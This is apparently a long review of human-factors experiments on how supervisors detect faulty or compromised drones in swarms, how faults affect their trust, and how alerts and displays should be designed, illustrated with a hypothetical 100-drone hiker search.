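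Asking the supervisor to confirm the swarm's verdict is useful only if the supervisor has other evidence. Watching the drones move may not be enough, since it is unclear whether people can tell a malicious robot from a faulty one. A disputed sighting is easier to settle. If one drone reports the hiker and three others contradict it, the software should show the supervisor the photograph before the swarm discards the report, and send another drone to look.

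## Laboratory studies of people watching degraded swarms

A supervisor who has to confirm that a drone is faulty or compromised may have little evidence except how it moves on a screen. Researchers have tested what people can detect from this movement, usually by showing volunteers short simulations without alerts. If people were good at this, they could catch faults that the software misses.

### Noticing that something is wrong

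Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, asked people to judge when a simulated flock had become degraded and how badly. A robot counted as degraded once it stopped moving in agreement with the others. People were poor at both judgements, as were participants in an earlier experiment that this one repeated.

The researchers also tried cluster analysis, in which software groups robots by, for example, how close together they are. The clusters correlated with the swarm's actual reliability. If 20 drones broke away from a flock of 100, the software might find one cluster of 80 and several small ones. A display could show the share of the swarm in the largest cluster, which is much easier to read than 100 moving dots.

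A correlation doesn't show how often such a display would be right, and the researchers want more work on running the analysis in real time. The display would also be wrong in some cases. A healthy swarm would form two clusters if it divided to pass a hill, while a swarm held in place by a stuck drone would probably stay in one, because the healthy drones keep close to it.

People judge a fault's effect on a swarm more accurately once it has visibly pulled the swarm off course. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, showed volunteers videos of six simulated drones. One or two of the drones had a motor fault that limited them to 40 or 70 per cent of normal speed and pushed them sideways. In the first task the drones flew to one destination, in the second they flew on to another, and in the third they received an order to divert halfway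 through the flight. People correctly judged whether the faulty drones were affecting the swarm 55 per cent of the time in the first task, 96 per cent in the second and 89 per cent in the third.

For a yes-or-no question, 55 per cent is little better than guessing. Pang and Liu explain that the errors had not yet built up enough to be obvious. However, the tasks always came in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Every video also contained a faulty drone, so the results don't show how often people would raise a false alarm about a healthy swarm.

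### Finding the robot responsible

As a fault spreads through a swarm, it can become easier to notice but harder to trace to the faulty robot. In Pang and Liu's simulations, each drone averages its velocity with those of its neighbours. Suppose all six drones are in range of one another and one keeps drifting sideways at one metre per second. If nothing else steers them, the healthy drones drift at 0.17 metres per second after one round of averaging and at 0.67 after six. By then the whole swarm is clearly off course, but the faulty drone is moving much like the rest.

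In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, the same two researchers tested whether people could find the one faulty drone in a swarm of six. Fifty volunteers watched the swarm carry out two tasks in an area 50 metres square. With ordinary averaging, the swarm ended up about 21 metres from its target in the first task and 10 metres in the second. In the first task, 51 per cent of people identified the group that contained the faulty drone, and 11 per cent identified the drone directly. In the second, 41 per cent found the drone from how the drones around it behaved, and 17 per cent from its own movement.

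Even if those percentages don't overlap, about four people in ten failed to locate the fault among only six drones. Yet on average, the volunteers rated the job as close to "easy". A supervisor could therefore pick the wrong drone and feel sure it was the right one.

Knowing roughly where the problem is could still be useful. The supervisor might circle that part of the map and have the software run diagnostic tests on the drones inside it, instead of choosing one drone by eye.

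Hunt and colleagues tested how well people keep track of individual drones in larger swarms. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones, in four colours, flocking across a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip, and at the end people had to name its colour. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. To take part, people had to get at least three of seven practice clips right, which someone guessing every time would do about one time in four.

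Hunt and colleagues graph accuracy for each swarm size, but they discuss only how it differed after a change in size. Larger swarms should be harder under a simple model in which a person can follow four drones and guesses the colour whenever a different one vanishes. That person would be right about 63 per cent of the time with eight drones and 38 per cent with 24. With 24 drones, they would have been following the one that vanished in only one clip in six, so more than half of their correct answers would be lucky guesses. Even a correct answer would not identify the drone, because six drones would share each colour if the colours were equally common.

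Hunt and colleagues point out that the task does not model real drone failure, because software could often flag a failure automatically, for example from a missing heartbeat. The drone with the drifting position sensor is harder for both software and people to detect, because it stays on the map and keeps moving. Other faults, such as a drone spinning on the spot, may be easier to see than a disappearance because they remain visible.

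*Human vs. Deep Neural Network Performance at a Leader Identification Task* (Deka, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compared people with a neural network at picking out the leader of a simulated swarm as it travelled to a goal whose location only the leader knew. An observer can, in principle, find the leader because it influences its neighbours slightly more than they influence it. A stuck robot that holds a swarm in place, or a compromised one that steers it, should be detectable in the same way.

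Eighty people each judged 50 clips lasting 10 to 13 seconds, with feedback after every clip. When the swarm was not hiding its leader, the network was right 86 per cent of the time and people 60 per cent. After the researchers trained the swarm to hide its leader from that network, the network's score fell to 13 per cent, while people scored 33 per cent. In three further tests, the swarm and the network trained against each other. People scored between 29 and 58 per cent, and the network between 16 and 36 per cent.

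The two kinds of score are not quite comparable, because each person gave one final answer, whereas the network was scored on the share of each clip for which its current guess was correct. The gaps are still wide enough to suggest that people and software fail in different ways. Software is probably better at finding an odd robot that is not designed to avoid detection, but an attacker who can train a robot against the detector may fool the detector more thoroughly than they would fool a person.

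The supervisor is still not a dependable backup. When the swarm had learned to hide its leader from the network, people missed the leader two times in three, even though they had practised and knew that every clip contained one. A real supervisor would not know whether there was anything to find. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of only 0.12.

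### Telling a malicious robot from a faulty one

In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked people to detect degraded behaviour in a simulated search-and-rescue swarm and to say whether faulty or malicious robots had caused it. Both tasks were difficult, and accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. People who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. The researchers concluded that performance would probably depend strongly on the task, and that operators would tend to need both specific training and a carefully designed swarm.

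Interaction made no clear difference, perhaps because seeing which drone disobeys an order is a less reliable test than it seems. A drone with dead motors and a compromised drone could both ignore the order, and a compromised drone could also obey it while continuing to send false reports. The comparison may also hide a benefit, because it was between people who happened to interact more or less, and some of those who interacted most may have done so because they were struggling.

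An alert should therefore not require the supervisor to judge from movement alone whether a drone is faulty or malicious. A message with an invalid digital signature would be better evidence. The swarm can ignore the drone's reports either way, so the distinction mainly affects what people do next. A faulty drone needs a technician, but if an attacker has altered one drone's software, somebody should check the other 99.

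### Workload as a swarm grows or shrinks

Hunt and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how changes in swarm size affect workload, which people rated from 1 to 7 after each clip. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms that grew by two drones, shrank by two or stayed the same size from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw changes of 4 to 16 drones.

Compared with when the swarm size had not changed, people generally rated their workload as the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease. Ten drones therefore tended to feel easier after eight than after twelve, as if some of the effort carried over from the larger swarm. This pattern disappeared when the size changed by eight or more. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell whenever the swarm grew by eight and rose whenever it shrank by eight.

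Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest and report no significance tests. The finding still matters because swarms often lose drones a few at a time. If the hiker search falls from 100 drones to 92 over an afternoon, a designer should not assume that the supervisor has proportionally more attention for alerts.

The researchers suggest easing operators in with small increases, and using larger changes to "shock" them out of the leftover workload. The second suggestion seems risky, because participants described large jumps as stressful and accuracy fell when the jump was upwards. If a designer does use the effect, removing several failed drones from the map at once looks safer than adding several replacements at once. Results from seven-second clips are also weak evidence about a long shift outdoors with real drones.

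### Whether faults lower trust in the whole swarm

People who notice faults may start to trust the swarm less. Someone with system-wide trust tends to judge all parts of a system by the behaviour of one, and psychologists call the resulting loss of trust in healthy parts the pull-down effect. Someone with component-specific trust instead judges each part on its own record. A supervisor who trusts the swarm too little may call off a search it could have finished, and one who trusts it too much may let a failing swarm continue.

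*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) followed up a 2020 study in which people had watched six recordings of simulated swarms looking for targets. Between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots in each recording were degraded. People were more willing to rely on the swarms with 5 or 15 per cent degraded than on those with 20 or 50 per cent. But everyone saw the same six recordings, so some other feature of a recording, such as an awkward route, could have influenced the ratings.

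In the 2021 study, each of 23 participants worked with a swarm of 256 simulated robots in six three-minute trials and earned ten cents for every target the swarm found. One minute into each trial, some of the robots degraded, and a panel on the screen reported this. The participant could then change the swarm's heading once, at any time, or leave it alone. Leaving it alone can be better, because a swarm sometimes needs time to settle before it responds well to a new command.

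After each trial, people rated how trustworthy the swarm was and how willing they were to rely on it, both out of five. The researchers also recorded how long each person waited before changing the heading, assuming that a person who trusted the swarm would wait longer.

| Robots degraded | Trustworthiness | Willingness to rely | Wait before stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 s |
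| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 s |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 s |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 s |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 s |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 s |

Trust was generally lower when more robots had degraded, but none of the three measures showed a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against the 2020 result, because the pandemic cut recruitment short and left only 23 participants. Hamdan and colleagues calculated that this sample gave them a good chance of detecting an effect only if degradation accounted for at least five per cent of the variation in the answers, and it accounted for three or four per cent. They add that the trials were harder to compare than recordings because each person's change of heading sent the swarm somewhere different.

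Even so, any effect appears modest. Losing half the swarm, or 128 robots, lowered the trustworthiness rating by only about 0.6 points compared with losing five per cent. The ratings were also unrelated to how long people waited before stepping in. Designers who want to know whether a display will make supervisors interfere too often should therefore measure interventions as well as ratings.

*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), a later online study, again found that people were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded robots. This held after the researchers accounted for how many targets each swarm had found. People also rated these swarms lower on staying together, avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring efficiently. The researchers interpret the results as support for system-wide trust.

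People can be right to rely less on a degraded swarm, even if it has found as many targets as a healthy one. If the hiker search starts the day with 100 drones, it has a 98.9 per cent chance of keeping the 90 it needs. If it starts with 92, it covers the ground almost as quickly at first, but the chance falls to about 16 per cent, so a supervisor would be wrong to trust both swarms equally for a full day's search.

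Trust also depends on whether the swarm limits the fault's effect. In the tests with 50 volunteers, Pang and Liu compared ordinary averaging with Trust-R, which reduces the faulty drone's influence. When the faulty drone pulled the swarm off course, people's average trust in the swarm was 1.9 out of five in one task and 2.2 in the other. When the swarm stayed roughly on course despite the same kind of faulty drone, the averages were 3.8 and 4.1. In *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) also had people judge normal swarms. People trusted a swarm that had corrected its behaviour more than a faulty one but less than a normal one.

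### Pilots who kept trusting the good drones

The clearest evidence against a pull-down effect comes from *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, a study of 13 experienced fighter pilots by Lyons, Mator and colleagues in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Dolan (2024) describes the method in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator alongside four drones. The pilot had to watch the drones for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

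The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable drones. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately. It made no detectable difference. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the study in other settings.

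Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found the opposite. People monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance system. An unreliable drone was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. When people worked with a low-reliability drone, they trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less. The change in use matters because in the study by Hamdan and colleagues the ratings had no connection with behaviour.

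### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the swarm studies asked people about the swarm as a whole, while the pilots and Jackson's participants judged individual drones. Suppose a person rates trust in each healthy robot as four out of five and in each broken one as one, then averages these scores to rate the swarm. A swarm with five per cent of its robots broken gets 3.85, and a swarm with half of them broken gets 2.5, even though the person trusts each healthy robot as much as before. Lower trust in a more degraded swarm is therefore compatible with system-wide trust but doesn't establish it.

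The pilots' results do conflict with those of Jackson's participants. Multitasking can't easily explain the difference, because both groups had other work to do. The difficulty of telling many robots apart can't easily explain it either, because the people who showed the pull-down effect watched only two drones. Experience is a plausible explanation, as the pilots had worked with aircraft systems for years and may have been used to judging each one separately.

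The proportion of bad experiences may matter as well. Each pilot made 24 observations of a drone, only four of which involved an unreliable one. In Jackson's experiment, the unreliable drone could be half of what a person was watching. The pilots may also have lost some trust in the good drones, but too little to detect with 13 people.

On balance, designers should expect visible faults to reduce ordinary operators' trust in a swarm somewhat. It is still unclear how much of that loss is unwarranted distrust of the healthy robots. Experienced operators may be less prone to this loss of trust, but one small study is not enough evidence to base a display design on.

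### Showing faults that do no harm

None of these experiments compared a display that showed harmless faults with one that hid them, so the choice has to rest on indirect evidence. There is a reasonable case for hiding them, because a red mark on the map for a drone that the others have already replaced may lead the supervisor to doubt, or interfere with, a swarm that is handling the fault.

But hiding them completely would leave the supervisor badly informed. The detection studies give little reason to think that people would notice the losses themselves, and a fault that does no harm now may matter later. The eighth lost drone in the hiker search may have no more effect on today's coverage than the first, but it leaves only two spares. A supervisor who had seen no sign of the earlier losses would trust the swarm too much when it was least able to absorb another failure.

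Capiola and colleagues recommend showing both how well the swarm is performing and how healthy it is, so that people don't give up on a working swarm or trust a failing one. For the hiker search, a single line could show both: "92 of 100 drones working, two spares left, search on schedule." Unlike a coloured dot on a map, this line puts a fault in proportion. Individual faults could go on the repair list, with each entry giving the defect and its consequence, such as "Drone 41: one motor lost, now relaying messages, search area covered by others."

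The wording should also state only what the software has detected. Hamdan and colleagues suggest that people might react very differently to a swarm that an enemy has corrupted than to one that rough terrain has damaged, though they have not tested this. If so, labelling a drone with a bad sensor as a "possible attack" could needlessly reduce people's trust in the whole swarm. "Reports ignored, cause unknown" would be accurate for both a faulty drone and a compromised one.

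A fault on the list should become an alert if the supervisor is about to give an order that depends on the drone. The drone that lost a motor can stay on the list while it relays messages, but the supervisor needs to know about the fault before sending the drone across the valley against the wind.

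## Laboratory studies of alerts and displays that mark individual robots

Software could mark faulty robots that a supervisor might otherwise miss on a moving map. Researchers have tested this mainly with three to eight simulated robots that work independently of one another. People generally notice faulty robots sooner with alerts, but alerts also change where people look and which problems they choose to deal with.

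### Warning icons for robots that go off course

Bahodi and colleagues asked 22 people, mostly students, to keep simulated robots on back-and-forth routes like those of a mapping drone. One participant chose to watch without stepping in, so the analysis covers 21. Each person completed four sessions of two and a half minutes, with three robots or six, and with or without warnings.

Every five seconds, one robot chosen at random veered 15 degrees off its route. After six seconds, it either returned by itself or stopped. Participants could intervene by selecting the robot in a list beside the map and then clicking on its route. Each robot earned ten points a second on its route, five off it and none once it had stopped. In the sessions with warnings, an orange icon appeared in the list beside any robot that had left its route. In the other sessions, participants had to spot the deviation on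 the map.

With six robots, warnings cut the median number of stopped robots from two to zero. People redirected stray robots about two seconds sooner on average, a useful gain when a robot may stop after six seconds. With three robots, people responded about one second sooner with warnings, but there was no clear difference in how many robots stopped. Warnings raised the average score by about 170 points, a small effect given that six robots that never left their routes would have earned 9,000 points in a session.

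The warnings came at 12 a minute, 120 times the target rate for alarms in a process plant. People could keep up because the session was short and each warning took a couple of clicks and needed no diagnosis.

More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than monitor them. Some participants lost track of the other robots. This did no harm in the experiment because every problem produced an icon. In the hiker search, a supervisor who watched only the list could overlook a side valley that no drone had entered, because no single drone would be at fault.

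### Problems that would have solved themselves

In the six-robot sessions, the median share of stray robots that recovered by themselves was 18 per cent without warnings and zero with them. The robots were equally able to recover in both cases, but people with warnings usually redirected them first.

People did not necessarily trust the robots more when they had no warnings. Two participants said they left more to the robots when there were six of them, but others said they had been too slow and the robot had recovered before they got to it. Seventeen of the 21 said they tried to redirect stray robots instead of waiting, partly because they could not tell which ones would recover.

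The scoring also encouraged them to step in. A robot lost ten points if a person redirected it after two seconds, but 30 if it recovered after six. Stepping in carried no penalty and required only attention, and the participants had no other job to do.

A real supervisor has other work, so an alert about a problem that would have resolved itself wastes time. Suppose 80 per cent of stray drones return to their routes within a minute, and each of the others would lose ten minutes of searching without help. An immediate alert saves two minutes of searching on average, but the interruption also takes two minutes of the supervisor's time. If the software waits a minute before sending an alert, it sends a fifth as many, and each saves about nine minutes.

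Waiting would have been a mistake in the experiment because a stray robot could stop after six seconds. The right delay depends on how soon the harm begins and how often robots recover before then. One participant suggested displaying the chance that a robot would recover by itself, so that people could decide which ones to leave alone. The software could also list a stray drone without an alert and raise one only if the drone failed to recover. Bahodi and colleagues did not test either idea.

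The software should still record recoveries, because a drone that strays ten times in an hour may have a fault. But people can read too much into repeats. Some participants came to distrust robots that had strayed more than once, and one wanted to switch such a robot off, although the program picked the straying robots at random. If 30 deviations fall at random among six robots, each robot has five on average, but in about half of sessions at least one robot has eight or more. The software should therefore check whether chance could explain a repeat count before presenting it as a warning sign.

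### All the alarms or one at a time

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University had participants supervise simulated wheeled robots searching an office building for disaster victims. The participants' main job was to spot victims in the robots' camera images and mark them on a map. Their second job was to rescue failed robots by manually driving each one to the next point on its route. The robots detected and reported their own failures.

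*Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared three displays for six robots. The first had no alarms. The second showed every robot's status on a panel, green for normal and yellow for a problem. The third showed one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, and the next appeared only after the person had rescued the affected robot or declared it dead.

Thirty people used each display for 15 minutes. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, give the delays, added up over each session:

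| Six robots | No alarms | All alarms | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before selecting failed robots | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Delay before selecting robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |

When the display showed all the alarms at once, people attended to both failures and victims faster, perhaps because they spent less time checking healthy robots. However, they did not find more victims, cover more ground or report a lower workload. Showing one alarm at a time was little better than showing none.

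In that experiment, every failure was equally hard to fix. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, used eight robots and four kinds of failure: a robot stuck against an obstacle, a frozen camera, a delay of two or three seconds in obeying commands, and a lost position on the map. They timed ten other people fixing each kind beforehand, so that one of the displays could show the quickest repair first.

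Doing the shortest repairs first reduces the average wait. If three repairs take six, two and one minutes and the person does them in that order, they finish after six, eight and nine minutes, an average of 7.7. In the reverse order, they finish after one, three and nine minutes, an average of 4.3.

Another 30 people tried three displays, with these average results:

| Eight robots | All alarms | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
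|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Neither the number of victims found nor overall workload differed clearly, but people were most frustrated when they could see all the alarms. Showing the quickest repair first gave a reasonable balance and was not the worst on any measure.

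When people could see all the alarms at once, they fixed about two more robots than when the alarms were shown in order of arrival, but they overlooked four more victims who appeared on camera. This suggests that a panel of failures can distract people from the main job. In the hiker search, a late repair matters much less than a missed hiker, so a possible sighting should stand out more on the display than a broken drone.

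### When software chooses the next robot

In the first experiment, people tended to do worse when they saw one alarm at a time than when they saw all of them. The repairs were all equally hard, so their order should have made no difference if people could switch to any robot with equal ease. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch less efficiently to a robot that software has chosen for them. People who choose freely can finish a thought and prepare for the next robot, while those who get a single alarm have to work out afresh where that robot is and what is around it.

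Another possible reason was that the software kept sending people to distant parts of the building. Lewis, Chien and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between successive robots in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*. In the first experiment, the average distance was almost the same whether people saw one alarm or all of them. In the second, it did not differ significantly between the three displays. Distance therefore doesn't explain the result, and the researchers say the cause is unsolved.

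Some of the disadvantage may come from hiding alarms. If three robots fail and the display shows one, the person may not discover the other two until later, even if they can switch easily between robots. A display that listed every alarm but required people to follow its order would separate the effect of hiding alarms from the effect of choosing the order for people. Until somebody tests that, the safer design is to keep all current alerts visible and recommend an order. Crandall and colleagues also favoured advice over instructions.

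Quickest first is a poor order when some problems are more urgent than others. Suppose three alerts are waiting in the hiker search:

| Alert | Time to handle | Searching lost per minute of delay | Loss rate divided by handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in the tree: ask a ground team to fetch it | 1 min | 0.1 min | 0.1 |
| Compromised drone: check a disputed photograph | 2 min | 3 min | 1.5 |
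| Drifting drone: find the ground it wrongly marked as searched | 4 min | 2 min | 0.5 |

If the supervisor does the quickest job first, the jobs finish after one, three and seven minutes, and the delays waste 0.1 + 9 + 14 = 23.1 minutes of searching. The last column gives a better order, with the photograph first, then the drifting drone, then the tree, which reduces the loss to 6 + 12 + 0.7 = 18.7 minutes. These figures are invented, and software would often have to guess them. None of these experiments tested this kind of ranking with people.

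### Missed faults and false alarms

The robots in the first two experiments reported every failure. In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) used alarms that missed some failures. Forty-eight students each supervised six robots for 15 minutes, using either the full panel or the display that put the quickest repair first. The alarms reported either 90 or 50 per cent of failures, and the students knew that the alarms were imperfect.

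With the full panel, people fixed more robots when the alarms were more complete. Those robots travelled further and passed more victims, but people marked a smaller share of the victims who came into view. When the alarms missed half the failures, people looked at the cameras more and marked a larger share. The display that put the quickest repair first gave similar results at both levels of alarm completeness. Each group had only 12 people, and several of the differences with the full panel fell just short of statistical significance.

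A statistical model of people's clicks showed that, when alarms were mostly complete, people with the full panel usually picked a robot from it, drove the robot clear, switched it back to automatic and returned to the panel. When half the failures went unreported, they no longer took a lack of alarms as proof that no robot had failed. After switching a robot back to automatic, they turned to the cameras about 30 per cent of the time, up from less than ten per cent.

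Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) had already reported from the same experiment, in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, that frequent alerts helped people fix robots but raised their workload. In the 2018 analysis, workload was highest when the full panel reported 90 per cent of failures, and lowest when the same alarms were arranged by quickest repair.

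This does not justify preferring a detector that misses half the faults, because the supervisor cannot choose which faults it misses. The expected-harm rule could reduce the workload without leaving out faults at random.

Human-factors researchers distinguish reliance (relaxing while there is no alert) from compliance (acting when there is one). Misses mainly weaken reliance, so people go back to checking for themselves, as the students did with the cameras. People respond late or not at all when there are too many false alarms, which mainly reduce compliance.

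Neither Bahodi and colleagues nor Chien and colleagues included false alarms, and the 2018 paper leaves them to future work. Bahodi and colleagues cite several studies from other settings in which false alarms reduced trust. They also describe an experiment on skid warnings in cars, where drivers who received more early warnings had less confidence in the system than those who received late ones. The drivers may have thought that the system could not recognise real danger, so an alert that is correct but too early can apparently seem false.

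In the example with 500 robots, about seven alerts in eight are false. If the supervisor came to ignore half of all alerts without knowing which were real, and the detector caught 90 per cent of faults, the supervisor would notice only 45 per cent of faults through its alerts.

Alerts that grow stronger with the danger may help. In a study of collision warnings described in the 2018 paper, drivers trusted such graded warnings more and responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance alarms. A swarm display could show a weak suspicion as a faint mark and use sound only for problems that need immediate action. It is not yet known how well this would work with a hundred drones.

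### Showing how robots fit together

A list of faults treats each robot separately, but in a swarm the problem may be how a robot is moving relative to the others. In *Experiments with an Ecological Interface for Monitoring Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach built a display of these relationships and tested it with physical Sony AIBO robot dogs.

In one task, the operator drove a lead robot while two others followed it in a triangle. The display showed each robot as a dot. The horizontal position of a follower's dot showed the robot's angle to the leader, and the vertical position showed its distance. Lines joined the dots, so a correct formation always made the same shape. A follower's dot grew when the robot began to lose track of the leader, and grew again when it lost the leader completely. A dashed line marked the distance at which a follower was likely to lose the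 leader. The program calculated all this from the robots' own sensors, without an overhead camera.

Twenty-five people tried this task on three courses. Adding the coordination display to the camera pictures generally made them faster and reduced how often a follower briefly lost the leader. On the two easier courses, people did best with the coordination display and only the leader's camera. On the hardest, they did best when they could also see the followers' cameras, probably because they needed to watch obstacles the leader had already passed. On the middle course, the spread in failures between operators fell by nearly two-thirds, so the display may have helped the weaker operators most.

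In the other task, 19 people each drove one of two robots that were pushing a bar together. They kept the bar straighter with the coordination display than with camera pictures. Adding the pictures to the display did not help further, because the task only required matching the other robot's speed.

These are strong results for physical robots, although the paper gives the total operating time as about 100 hours in one passage and over 50 in another. The experiments tested the display as a whole, so they don't show how much the growing dots contributed. The operators were also driving a robot, whereas a swarm supervisor mostly watches.

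The joined-up shape would become a tangle with 100 drones. A designer could keep the idea by plotting how far each drone is from where it should be relative to its neighbours. Healthy drones would cluster near zero, including the two relays over the ridge if the software knew where they were supposed to hover. A stuck drone would move steadily out of the cluster. But the drone with the drifting sensor could stay in it if the plot used its own reported position.

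### Dots, heat maps and colours

A display for a large swarm can draw every drone or show only where drones are dense. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people a 35-second video of 50 simulated drones as dots, then one with a heat map. Seventy-nine preferred the heat map for larger swarms and 72 preferred it when time was short, but 74 preferred the dots for detecting errors.

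These are preferences, and no participant had to find a faulty drone. Seeing the dots first may also have affected how participants compared the displays. Still, the answers suggest that it would be reasonable to use a heat map as the main view and make individual drones available for diagnosis, as Divband Soorati and colleagues propose.

They then built an interface with two maps, one showing what the swarm had found and the other showing the level of confidence in the findings for each area. Confidence rises when a drone visits an area and slowly falls afterwards. Fifteen computer scientists used the interface to direct 15 simulated drones towards a moving disaster. Clicking on an area that needed exploring led to almost the same accuracy as choosing drones individually, and both methods did better than leaving the swarm alone. A supervisor may therefore be able to guide a search without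 selecting individual drones, even if they sometimes need to inspect one.

A confidence map could hide a fault. A drone caught in a tree would keep refreshing the map around it, making that area look thoroughly searched. A drone that had drifted from its recorded position would raise confidence in places it had never seen. The map would be safer if software removed the contributions of suspect drones or shaded them differently.

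In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) used colour to show each robot's state on a tablet. Thirty-one people guided 20 simulated robots to a target in an arena 120 metres square. Working robots were dark blue, trapped ones yellow and deactivated ones light blue. People could free a trapped robot by swiping near it, which pushed every robot within a set distance. They could not select robots individually, because tapping the right one is difficult when several are close together.

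Messages warned people about hazards and gave their grid coordinates. People could tap a grid square to mark it as dangerous, and the robots then avoided it. The hazards were scattered, moving or spreading, and each person faced each kind twice. In 98 per cent of the 186 runs, at least one robot finished within 12 metres of the target, and in 94 per cent at least half the robots survived. The median loss was 3.5 robots with scattered hazards, 4.5 with spreading ones and seven with moving ones. Spreading hazards left the swarm furthest from the target.

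Every participant used the same interface, so the study can't show whether the colours or messages helped. The messages are still a useful model, because each concerned a danger to many robots and arrived in time for people to prevent the losses. With 20 robots, one warning about a hazard could replace several alerts about dead robots.

Wattearachchi and colleagues also report that people stayed aware of the situation across repeated attempts, and that some kinds of awareness were associated with better performance. They measured this in more detail in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*. Experiments on alerts would benefit from similar measurements, because Bahodi's participants reacted faster but some lost track of the team as a whole.

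### Five ways to mark a robot

*Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of 55 articles, found very little guidance for designers. The options below can be combined.

| Method | Main advantage | Main problem with 100 drones | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the map | Shows where the drone is and what is near it | Marks overlap when drones fly close together | Most people preferred individual dots for finding errors; nobody measured whether they found more |
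| Status list | Names the drone and its problem | Draws attention away from the map | Faster reactions with six robots |
| Ranked queue | Suggests what to do first | Can hide other problems or rank them wrongly | Quickest first did about as well as a full list with eight robots; no test of ranking by harm |
| Grouped alert | Gives one cause for many symptoms | Can hide a drone with a separate fault | The tablet study used hazard messages but had no comparison |
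| Details on request | Keeps the screen clear | The supervisor has to know when to ask | No direct comparison in these studies |

Five of Bahodi's participants wanted warnings on the map as well as in the list, so that they would not have to keep looking back and forth. Selecting a drone in one could highlight it in the other.

The display could show a drone's camera picture, the evidence for its fault and its recent history only when the supervisor asks for them, because showing all this for every drone would quickly overload the supervisor. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) examined ways of explaining what drones were doing, but it used prerecorded videos, so participants could not open further details. It also covered no more than two simultaneous events, whereas a gust of wind might cause dozens.

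### From eight robots to a hundred

In the experiment with eight robots, people fixed about 17 failures in 15 minutes, or one per robot every seven minutes. At the rate in the earlier 500-robot example, one fault per robot every 100 hours, the hiker search would have about one fault an hour. The participants were constantly busy with repairs, but the search supervisor might hear nothing for a long time and then have to respond while talking to the ground team. People who react within seconds when alerts are frequent may react more slowly after a quiet hour.

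Six or eight robots also fit on one panel, where a person can see every status at a glance. Showing 100 drones this way would take 100 tiles, nearly all of them green, so the panel would have to show only the exceptions. The supervisor would then no longer get regular confirmation that each drone is healthy, and might not notice if the detector had stopped working. To make such a failure easier to notice, the display could show when the last check of the swarm finished.

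The simulated robots also failed one at a time and did not slow each other down. In a swarm, one stuck drone can slow its neighbours, and a change in the wind can set off 50 alerts at once. Some findings, such as faster reactions to a clearly marked fault, seem likely to apply to swarms, but the measured numbers probably won't. The experiments also can't show how many alerts a swarm supervisor could handle.

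### A display for the hiker search

The supervisor's screen could look like this at 14:25, with the four troubled drones all detected:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summary line | "96 of 100 drones working normally, six spares left, search on schedule" | Inferred from studies of trust |
| Map | Searched ground as shading, with only the drones that need attention drawn and numbered | People preferred each element for its own purpose; the combination is untested |
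| Alert list | All three current alerts, visible together | Tested with six and eight robots |
| Order of the list | 1. Drone 77: disputed sighting, photograph ready. 2. Drone 23: position drifting since 13:40, ground needs searching again. 3. Drone 58: stuck in tree, fetch before dark | Ranking by cost of delay is inferred |
| Repair list, closed until needed | "Drone 41: one motor lost, now relaying messages" | Inferred |
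| Details on request | Camera, reason for the alert and recent history | Inferred |

The two healthy relays are unmarked because they are where they should be. A possible sighting of the hiker from any trusted drone would appear above all three alerts. If a gust pushed 40 drones out of position, they would share one wind alert, but a drone with a dead motor would keep its own entry.

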